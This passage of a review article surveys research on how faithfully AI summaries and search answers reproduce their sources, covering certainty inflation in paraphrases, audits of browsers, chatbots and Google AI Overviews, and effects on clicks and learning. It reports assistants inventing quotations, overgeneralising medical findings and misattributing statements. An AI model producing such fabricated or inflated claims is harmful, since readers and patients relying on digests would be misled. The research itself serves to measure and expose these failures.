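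The experiments did not test credibility and factual recall on the same text, so they do not show that people trust a text more as it loses its facts. Readers of the relayed library article noticed that something was missing and rated it lower for how much information it gave them (2.86 against 3.49). The sweetener originals were deliberately extreme, and the most assertive one called its claim a "mathematical fact", so a more moderate version could easily sound more sensible. Still, the relayed versions of the cautious and overconfident originals sounded almost equally sure, so a reader could no longer tell them apart.

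### How a rewrite changes certainty

Certainty is harder to track than names or numbers, because a rewrite can keep every fact and still make a claim sound more certain. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a chest X-ray report. The radiologist had mentioned a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A small language model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might begin treating the disease too soon.

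Suppose that c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. The change in certainty is then

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than the source, which is certainty inflation. Belem and colleagues define *certainty distortion* as the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero, so it counts changes in both directions.

They have another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts instead of calculating c for each one separately, because automatic scores for single texts missed small differences. They don't tell it which text is the original. It examines the expressions of certainty in each and rates which text states the main finding more confidently, on a five-point scale with "no clear difference" in the middle. It then repeats the comparison with the texts in the opposite order. If the two ratings agree on the direction but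 not the size of the difference, the smaller difference counts. If the ratings point in opposite directions, the pair counts as unchanged.

To check this method, Belem and colleagues had 129 people judge 240 pairs of texts. They agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's judgements correlated better with the human average than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34). The method is therefore reasonable for comparing rates over hundreds of texts, but people could easily dispute its result for a single sentence.

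The main experiment used 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from X-ray reports. The team had selected half of the X-ray sentences because they contained a hedge or similar expression. Five models paraphrased all the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings as news for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simple language for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the level of certainty.

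| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray sentences, paraphrased | X-ray sentences, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Two models writing news had the highest rates, about 75%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally often on the scientific findings. Llama also lowered the certainty of X-ray sentences more often than it raised it.

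By the same measure, human-written news about these findings differed from the source in certainty in 23.9% of cases, less often than the models' text did. The comparison is loose, because the journalists had other aims and may have had more information than a single sentence. But it suggests that the models were not just reproducing the usual habits of science journalism.

Most digests condense a whole document. When the models rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both texts. These rates were lower, but the changes were more one-sided, with increases 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, depending on the model. Belem and colleagues regard this as initial evidence because they have not compared the whole-document version of their measure with human judgements in the same way.

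The sweetener chains seem to conflict with these results, because relaying made assertive texts in them less certain. Both could be true if models tend to drift towards a middle level of certainty and most scientific and medical sentences start below it. Belem and colleagues did find that models often lowered the certainty of the most confident findings. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the findings that were already confident, which a drift towards the middle does not explain.

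#### Repeated paraphrasing and better instructions

Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output until it had produced five versions, and compared each one with the original. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed nearly flat. With the scientific findings, most of the change came at the first paraphrase. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words, which left more for later paraphrases to weaken.

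Better instructions helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original certainty. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrased findings and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance. This would reduce the bias across a large collection of digests, but someone reading one digest would still have about a 40% chance of getting the wrong impression of how sure the researchers were.

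Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word, made certainty distortion worse. Mohamed and colleagues had found that controlling the temperature reduced other kinds of loss, so a setting that helps preserve facts may still lose hedges.

### How closely the chains resemble real digests

Results from these chains depend heavily on the instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human groups, reruns an earlier 15-step chain. The original prompt told each model to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from its original meaning significantly faster, and the drift was statistically indistinguishable from that in chains whose prompt asked for inaccuracy. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked for only "the important parts", which allowed their model to leave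 things out.

Their experiment with emotional posts shows that changing one instruction can have a large effect. A post from someone anxious about a new job still read as anxious in 96% of chains after 100 relays between AI agents. The next instruction was to share it with a human reader. After that one step, only 27% still read as anxious, and more than half had become hopeful.

Stronger models can relay facts almost perfectly when told to keep everything. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave models short work briefs containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and software versions, and told them to pass on the complete brief. After six steps, a strong model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) preserved at least 97% of the facts in each of five formats. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, preserved 61% to 82%. This suggests that the story about the lorry driver was garbled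 because the models in that experiment were weak, as well as because repeated translation is difficult. But Zeng's models did not have to choose what to omit, which is the main task in writing a digest.

Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In chains of the smaller model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third step. The wrong name was still there after the sixth step in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The brief contained no other clue to the right name, so the model could not have corrected it without another source. Zeng did not repeat this test with the stronger model, but it would have faced the same problem.

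A model that gets names and deadlines right may still get hedges wrong. Belem and colleagues tested larger versions of three of their models, and none eliminated the problem. When writing news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of findings, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The full GPT-5.4 did no better than the nano version (46.1% against 44.3%). Larger models were not consistently better at paraphrasing X-ray sentences.

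Most real digests also pass through only a few steps, far fewer than 100, and each step has a different writer and purpose. Most of these experiments instead repeat one task with one model. The final text of a long chain is therefore a poor guide to what people usually read. The early steps are more relevant, and hedges were among the first things lost. In the library article, half of them disappeared after a single relay.

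## Audits of AI digests against their sources

Researchers measure the accuracy of AI digests by comparing summaries and answers from chatbots, browsers and search pages with the documents they came from. Headline error rates in four large audits vary from 11% to 73%, mainly because the auditors set the systems different tasks and counted different things as errors.

### Summaries of a single document

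The simplest task for a model is to summarize one text that it has in full. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models on this task, collecting 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. The newest models, tested in March 2025, included ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

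The audit's test for overgeneralisation was the wording of the conclusion. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people without saying how many or which ones, put the result in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one research team concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. This summary omits the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it calls the drug safe, which the team's conclusion did not.

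Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked LLaMA 3.3 for summaries, 89 of the 100 summaries had one, an excess of 69 percentage points. The widely quoted "26% to 73%" is the range of this excess across DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 under three different prompts. For the Claude models, the excess ranged from −1 to 20 percentage points, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

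Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its excess fell from 11% to 4%. Setting the temperature to zero cut the odds by 76%, although Belem and colleagues found that the same setting worsened certainty distortion.

Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, so the models' summaries could be compared directly with human ones. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Because this ratio compares odds rather than percentages, a rate of 40% in the experts' summaries, for example, would correspond to 76% in the models'. The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, so press officers might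 have done worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict test that counts changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" as overgeneralisation, although many readers would hardly notice the difference. They also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. Their percentages therefore probably exceed the share of summaries that would mislead a doctor.

The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may no longer apply. But newer models did worse than older ones in most of the comparisons, so it would be unwise to assume that the problem has disappeared. The 2026 models in Belem and colleagues' experiments still changed the certainty of many findings. However, a model could preserve a hedge and still drop the description of the patients, or the reverse.

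*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems: Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, browsers that can summarise the page a reader has open. The team sampled political news articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, and had all three browsers summarise them in February and March 2026. This produced 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles.

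GPT-5.5 then split each summary into sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the model could neither confirm nor rule out from the article. The share of supported sentences was 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. The outlet's political leaning made almost no difference. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels on 94% of 880 sampled sentences.

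Xia and colleagues read the same sample to see what had gone wrong. A human annotator classed 19 of the sentences as contradicted and 144 as unverifiable. The most common fault was misattribution. For example, if one person had said X and another Y, a summary might report that each had said both. Another fault was exaggerated wording. One article reported that Donald Trump had made few attempts to win over Nikki Haley's supporters, but the summary said he had made none.

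Only 9 of these 163 sentences were invented, but each was in a different summary, so one in ten of the 90 summaries sampled contained an invented sentence.

However, 38 of the 144 unverifiable sentences were either accurate background or drawn from elsewhere on the page, such as the title of a video. In one of the "contradictions", the summary corrected an article that had given the title of a chapter in Anthony Fauci's memoir as the title of the book. An *unsupported claim*, a statement in a digest that its cited source contradicts or does not contain, can therefore be true.

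This method also cannot detect omissions, because it checks only the sentences in the summary. A summary of a drug trial could score 100% without mentioning the primary outcome.

### Answers drawn from several sources

To answer a question, an AI assistant has to find suitable sources and work out which are current before it can summarise them. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested this with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, as described in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, the broadcasters put the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether they mixed up opinion and fact or included opinions the assistant had added.

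The auditors found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most frequent significant problem (31%), ahead of accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support and answers without any sources.

Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. Without Gemini, the overall figure would fall from 45% to about 34%. The four assistants were much closer on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

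Some mistakes came from outdated information. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each still named him as the current pope weeks later, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other mistakes were fabrications. Perplexity invented quotations from the union and the city council in an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, and reworded a real one from the union's leader. Of the 1,053 answers that included direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

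The results varied widely by question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could therefore have produced a very different headline figure.

The broadcasters also began each question with a request for their own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Few ordinary users would add this, and it gave the assistants another way to fail. The journalists may have judged strictly, because the assistants compete with their employers for readers and reuse their employers' work.

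The assistants were improving at the time. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in spring 2025, even though the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second. Both rounds were small (362 and 237 answers), and their methods differed slightly. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 45% figure, which was based on answers that were by then more than a year old. It also cited a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

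Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, report more recent results for a more widely used product. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google from a computer in the United States. Google returned an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions.

A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, broke each Overview into single factual claims and compared them with the text of every page the Overview cited. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims.

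| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. (a cited page gave this time for the previous year) |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another cited page gave 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around the Moon without entering orbit) |
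| Not mentioned | 7.0% | The ticket seller AXS has tickets for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to the headline figure of 11.0% unsupported. The true figure may be lower, because the team did not collect text from social media and video sites. About 60% of the claims marked "contradicted" or "not mentioned" came from Overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts also failed the check only because the cited page had changed before the team saved it.

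Xu and colleagues checked 100 of Grok's verdicts by hand and found two mistakes, both in the Overview's favour, so the verdicts seem slightly lenient. A range of 5% to 11% is therefore reasonable for these searches. About half of the searches were about sport and only 0.5% were about health. The cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest share for any topic, but that figure is based on only 74 Overviews.

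### How credible the cited sites are

An Overview that faithfully reports an unreliable page can still be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether the pages Google cites in Overviews are more or less credible than its ordinary results. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) submitted more than 11,000 real search queries to Google in 2024 and 2025, eventually simulating searches from 243 countries. They found that AI Overviews linked to significantly more low-credibility sites than the ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found the opposite. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, while the other links on the first page averaged 0.61.

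The two teams used different ratings, but this does not fully explain their disagreement. Aral and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which had rated only about a fifth of the sites, and merged its "medium" category with "low". Xu and colleagues used a score that combines several sets of expert and public ratings and covered 60% of the Overviews' links and 49% of the others. When they repeated the comparison with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings for factual reporting, the Overviews still scored higher. The searches also differed. Aral's team used stored collections of general queries, while Xu's used topics that were popular that day. Google may also have changed how it selects pages between the two studies.

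The credibility advantage that Xu and colleagues found for Overviews seems to come largely from linking less to social media. Half of the ordinary first-page links led to sites such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14% of the links in Overviews. When the team counted only sites that also appeared in another list of ratings, the difference in credibility nearly vanished, falling to 0.008. This suggests that Overviews are not much better than ordinary results at choosing among news sites.

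The comparison also depends on how far down the page people look. The top-ranked result had an average credibility of 0.78, slightly above the 0.74 of the Overviews for the same searches. The top three results also scored slightly higher than the Overviews, which scored higher only when Xu and colleagues counted the first ten links. The Overview might therefore give a more credible source to someone who would have scrolled down the page, but not to someone who would have opened the first result.

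Xu and colleagues conclude that the credibility of the sources and the accuracy of the claims are largely independent. If so, citing more credible sites would not make the summaries more faithful. Their averages by topic give some reason to doubt this, since the five topics with the best-supported claims (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) are all among the six with the most credible sources. But a pattern across topics may not hold for individual answers, and topics differ in many other ways. Every topic had unsupported claims, including those with the most credible sources.

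These audits can check only answers that cite a source. In Aral and colleagues' data, 50% of Overviews about Covid showed references, compared with 92% of those on other subjects. Every Overview in Xu and colleagues' later sample cited at least one page.

### Why the headline rates differ

| Audit | Digests collected | Task | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Up to March 2025 | Summarise one abstract | Excess of summaries with a generalised conclusion | 26% to 73% for three models |
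| EBU | May and June 2025 | Answer a news question | Answers with a significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Xia and colleagues | February and March 2026 | Summarise one news article | Sentences that the article does not fully support | 17.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | March and April 2026 | Answer a search query | Claims that the cited pages do not support | 11.0% |

An assistant that answers a question can choose an outdated page or omit its source, which cannot happen when a browser summarises an open article. The EBU's 45% figure includes these failures, as well as missing context and misplaced opinions. If we count only statements that the source contradicts, the error rates in the two 2026 audits are similar, at 2.5% of sentences in one and 2.7% of claims in the other.

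The unit matters just as much, because an answer with many claims has many chances to contain a mistake. If each claim has a probability p of being unsupported, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 11% of claims are unsupported, as Xu and colleagues found, and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim. The chance is 34% for claims that a cited page contradicts or about which the cited pages conflict (4.1% of claims), and 24% for those that are simply contradicted (2.7%).

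However, errors are not really independent. The Overviews averaged 13 claims each, so the formula predicts that 78% would include an unsupported claim, but 58% did. The gap is partly because some Overviews were much shorter than others, but errors also cluster. In 205 Overviews, the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims. The 69% for ten claims is therefore probably too high, and readers get many sound answers and a few very bad ones.

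The same conversion makes the news audits look less contradictory. Xia and colleagues present their 82.8% as a correction to the pessimistic results of earlier audits such as the EBU's. But every sentence was supported in only 25% of Edge's summaries, 42% of Comet's and 12% of Chrome's. On average, about 73% of the summaries had at least one flaw, close to the 81% of answers in which the EBU's journalists found at least a minor issue. Most of the flaws in the browser summaries were small, and the browsers had an easier task and newer software, which should also have helped. Still, much of the apparent improvement comes from counting sentences instead of whole texts.

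Edge ranked first by share of supported sentences, but Comet had the most summaries without a flaw.

### Comparing AI and human errors

In the audits of medical papers, about 17% of human quotations were wrong in some respect and 8% were seriously wrong. In the better-documented audits, the rates were about a fifth and a tenth. The 2026 figures for AI digests are in the same range, at 11% of claims and 17% of sentences.

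AI digests and human authors do about equally well when judged by the same standard. Auditors of medical papers class an error as major if the source contradicts the claim or simply fails to support it, and the rate of such errors is 8%. The equivalent for Overviews is close to the full 11.0%, or 5.3% on the most generous assumption about the missing pages. The 2.7% of Overview claims that a cited page contradicts is not comparable with the 8%, because it leaves out unsupported claims and so makes AI look three times as reliable as human authors.

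Even this comparison is rough. Medical authors were citing technical findings, while many of the Overviews dealt with match schedules and film awards, which are easier to report correctly. Specialists judged the human quotations, but language models judged nearly all of the AI claims. The AI systems also had the source text available as they wrote, which human authors often do not.

It is fairer to compare people and models on the same text. Peters and Chin-Yee did this with the 100 medical articles, and the experts overgeneralised much less than the models. In Belem and colleagues' looser comparison, journalists changed the certainty of scientific findings less often than models. Both comparisons measured the scope and certainty of claims rather than their basic facts, and the first used older models and unusually well-qualified writers. The evidence so far suggests that AI digests are about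 as reliable as human citations on plain facts and less reliable on the scope and certainty of findings.

### Whether neutral wording removes bias or information

Xia and colleagues also used language models to rate each article and summary for political slant, stance towards each party and negative emotion. The table shows how often the summaries toned these features down, averaged across the three browsers.

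| Feature of the original article | Share of summaries that toned it down |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning slant | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning slant | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 22.6% |
| Anger | 56.1% |
| Fear | 21.2% |

Most slanted articles thus kept their slant when summarized, and about 95% of ideologically neutral articles got neutral summaries. The browsers added anger to the summaries of only 2.3% of articles that had none, but they added fear to the summaries of 11.7% of articles without fear.

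The browsers softened praise of Republicans nearly twice as often as criticism of them, but softened praise and criticism of Democrats at almost equal rates. After reading 20 of the articles closely, Xia and colleagues suggested that the articles themselves partly explain the difference. Articles hostile to Republicans tended to consist entirely of criticism, which any faithful summary has to include. Criticism of Democrats was more often a side theme in an article praising Republicans, and a short summary can easily drop it.

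This does not fully explain why Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge usually opened with a phrase such as "a clear, concise summary", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favourable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favourable to Democrats. The other two browsers showed no significant difference between left-leaning and right-leaning articles.

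These results could mean that the browsers remove bias. A reader who wants to know what happened in a congressional vote loses nothing when a browser removes the anger from a report about it. Xia and colleagues note that partisan news increases hostility between parties and that negative reporting drives many people away from the news altogether. Boutron's team removed spin from medical abstracts by hand to make them less misleading, and a browser that did this reliably for news would be useful.

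The other reading is that the browsers remove information. A journalist's tone can convey how urgent or serious an event is, and an open slant at least lets readers see where the writer stands. Comet wrote that one article "argues" that blaming Trump for something is misleading. Edge wrote that the same article "discusses whether" Trump is responsible and argues that a critic oversimplified the facts. Edge's version is calmer, but it is less clear about what the author was trying to prove.

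Cutting an insult from a news report leaves the facts intact, but softening the main argument of an opinion piece misreports it, much as a quotation error does. Xia and colleagues score both as a reduction in bias, so their totals don't show how often each happened. The scores are also approximate. On a test set of 25 articles and their 75 summaries, the automatic ratings matched a human annotator's 80% of the time for ideology and 74% for fear.

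Shortening can also make an article sound more alarming without adding false facts, as it did with two news articles. An MSNBC article took 20 paragraphs, with quotations from both sides, to explain why a promised government payment was unlikely, while the summaries opened by saying it was almost certainly not going to happen. Another article began with the news that firefighters had brought a fire under control, but its summaries began with the fire breaking out.

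Articles that disagreed with their own outlet were especially likely to lose their slant in the summaries. The browsers toned down 62% of right-leaning articles in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% of those in centrist ones. When summaries of neutral articles were slanted, they tended to lean towards the outlet's usual position. In right-leaning outlets, 9% of neutral articles got a right-leaning summary and 1% a left-leaning one. The sample had few dissenting articles, and those in partisan outlets may have been milder to begin with. But if the pattern holds, someone who reads only the summaries will find each outlet more uniform in its opinions than it is.

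## What readers do and believe after reading a digest

Browsing records and a large experiment show how often people open the sources behind an AI digest, but it is harder to establish what happens to readers who stop at the digest. A reader who only wants to know when a shop closes loses nothing by not clicking, while one trying to understand a medical treatment may learn less than the source would have taught them or come to believe something false. Clicking, learning and false beliefs each need separate evidence, because a person can click less and know just as much, or know a great deal and still be wrong about one important point.

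### How often people open the sources

The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different Google searches produced an AI Overview. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues report that people clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one, although this counts just the first three sources. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an Overview (26% of visits) than after visiting one without (16%).

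These figures do not prove that Overviews cause people to click less, because Google does not show Overviews at random. They appeared more often for long searches and for questions. Someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound wants a number and might not have clicked even without an Overview. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and grammar of each search and for each person's general tendency to click, and the differences remained significant. But two searches with similar wording can have different purposes. The team also had to collect the results pages again in April, and an Overview that appeared then may not have appeared in March.

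Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these problems by deciding at random who would see an Overview. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a Chrome extension and kept it for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches. More than 95% of the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or were unsure.

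The extension recorded when Google would have shown an Overview, even if the extension then removed it. Google would have shown one in about 42% of searches. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without an Overview.

| Type of search | Measure | Google unchanged | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers an Overview | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
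| Triggers an Overview | Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Does not trigger one | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Does not trigger one | Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

The last two rows check the method, because they cover pages where the extension had nothing to remove. The two groups behaved almost identically on those pages. On pages where the extension did remove an Overview, people clicked much more. The clicks in the table exclude advertisements but include links inside the Overview, so the visits that Overviews send to their sources do not make up for the visits they prevent. People who saw Overviews did not search more often than people who didn't see them, and the two groups clicked on advertisements about equally often.

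In the April version of their paper, Agarwal and Sen estimated that an Overview reduces clicks by 38% and makes a search without a click 33% more likely. They revised the paper in June, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The newer estimates, which they also gave in a ProMarket article, are 39.8% and 34.5%. These are all relative changes. The share of searches without a click rose by 18 percentage points, from 54% to 72%.

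These results also show how much Pew's comparison could overstate the effect of Overviews. If Agarwal and Sen had looked only at the group with unchanged Google pages, as Pew had to, they would have found 44% fewer searches with a click when there was an Overview (28% against 50%). With random assignment, the reduction was 39% (28% against 46%). Searches that trigger an Overview would attract slightly fewer clicks even without one, but the Overview accounts for most of the difference.

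Nearly all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. Overviews lower down made no difference (0.68 against 0.69), although Google may place them lower for different kinds of search. The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks, with the first result losing about half. In the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, the first result was on average slightly more credible than the sites that Overviews cited.

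After two weeks, people whose Overviews were hidden and people who still saw them gave similar ratings for how easily they found information and how good the results were. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the experience of searching. But general ratings given after two weeks could easily fail to reflect a few seconds saved on each search, and they don't measure whether people found correct answers.

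The evidence from the AI Mode group is weaker because many of its members removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed clicked through to websites much less than people using ordinary Google, but they were probably the ones who liked AI answers best.

#### What an Overview replaces

Suppose people make 100 searches that trigger an Overview, and the Overview never prompts a click that would not have happened without it. By the April figures, 28 searches lead to a click with or without the Overview, 54 lead to no click either way, and 18 lead to a click only if the Overview is hidden. The Overview therefore replaces a page the reader would have opened in only 18 searches. In the 54, the reader would otherwise have seen only the headlines and short extracts on the results page, and a mostly accurate paragraph could well teach them more.

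People therefore often didn't click even without Overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68% of all US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Some of the 18 lost clicks must have been to shops, recipes and timetables, where skipping the page has little effect on what people know about the world. Agarwal and Sen had not yet separated the results by type of search, so their experiment cannot show how many people would have read a study or a news report.

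#### Clicks from chatbots and academic search

People open other websites even less often when they use a chatbot. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025, while OpenAI was introducing web search in ChatGPT. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. The corresponding figure for Google was 9.6%.

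The comparison is uneven, because many people open ChatGPT to draft a letter or write a program, and the model answers without searching the web. But a session can include several questions, so it has more chances to lead to a site visit than a single search. Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed, but the gap remained when they compared the two services within the same households and adjusted for the kinds of sites people were browsing at the time. Links people followed from ChatGPT led to reference, academic and technical sites more often than links from Google did, so the few who leave the chatbot may be unusually interested in the source.

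Chatbots can also reduce clicks by replacing searches. After households started using ChatGPT, their use of ordinary search engines rose briefly, then fell, and by weeks 20 to 30 it was down by about 39% of its earlier average. But these households had chosen when to start, perhaps because their needs were changing. For a fairer test, Shi and colleagues compared existing ChatGPT users with existing users of Google's Gemini before and after OpenAI opened web search to people without an account in February 2025. They found no detectable overall change in ordinary searches, but households that had searched little before February 2025 cut their searches by 3.71 a week, or about 36%. The data are more than a year old, and ChatGPT has since become a much larger search service. Shi and colleagues cite a November 2026 report by OpenAI that its search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

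Researchers looking for literature have more reason to open the documents. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) added AI summaries of the top five results to a social science search engine. Thirty people used it with and without the summaries. They rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full, and they clicked on slightly fewer results when summaries were available. They rated workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence more favourably with the summaries, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With 30 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

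Before the experiment, Schott and colleagues checked the model's summaries for ten searches against the catalogue entries, and only five were fully correct. One fault was omitting some of a search's five results, and someone choosing what to read from the summary might overlook those documents. Schott and colleagues also mention an eye-tracking study in which Overviews attracted attention but did not change how often people clicked. Agarwal and Sen's experiment deserves more weight because it recorded tens of thousands of ordinary searches.

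Digests can also lead people to the source. *Design AI-Generated Summaries for Online Video Platforms* reports a field experiment that compared two styles of summary on a video-sharing site. Viewers watched fewer videos when the summaries gave them the information they wanted. Summaries written to make viewers curious increased viewing of history and humanities videos but reduced viewing of science videos, apparently because they got in the way of people looking for information. A digest that answers readers' questions thus gives them less reason to open the source, but withholding the answer makes the digest less useful to those who need nothing more.

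### What readers learn

In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested whether people learn less deeply from a language model's answers than from ordinary web links. Participants used one or the other to research a practical subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for somebody else. Those who had used the AI answers wrote shorter and less original advice, and other people were less inclined to follow it, even when the AI answer and the web pages contained the same core facts.

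Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who open several pages have to work out for themselves how the information fits together, while a summary does this for them. But advice is only an indirect measure of knowledge. The people who had used AI answers also felt less invested in the advice they wrote, so they may have known more than they bothered to write down. Testing people on the subject would help separate lower effort from shallower understanding.

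Other experiments have found advantages for digests. Schott and colleagues describe earlier research in which people completed search tasks faster with AI tools than with ordinary search, and in some cases more successfully. But in the same research, their accuracy dropped significantly on difficult questions that the model got wrong. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, cite evidence that people who read a summary written without AI remembered more and applied it better than people who read the full text.

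These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of learning. A short text makes its main points easy to find and remember, but readers cannot learn what it leaves out, and they get no practice in comparing sources. An accurate digest may be better for someone who needs the result of a trial, but it has probably dropped details needed to advise a patient who may differ from the people in the trial.

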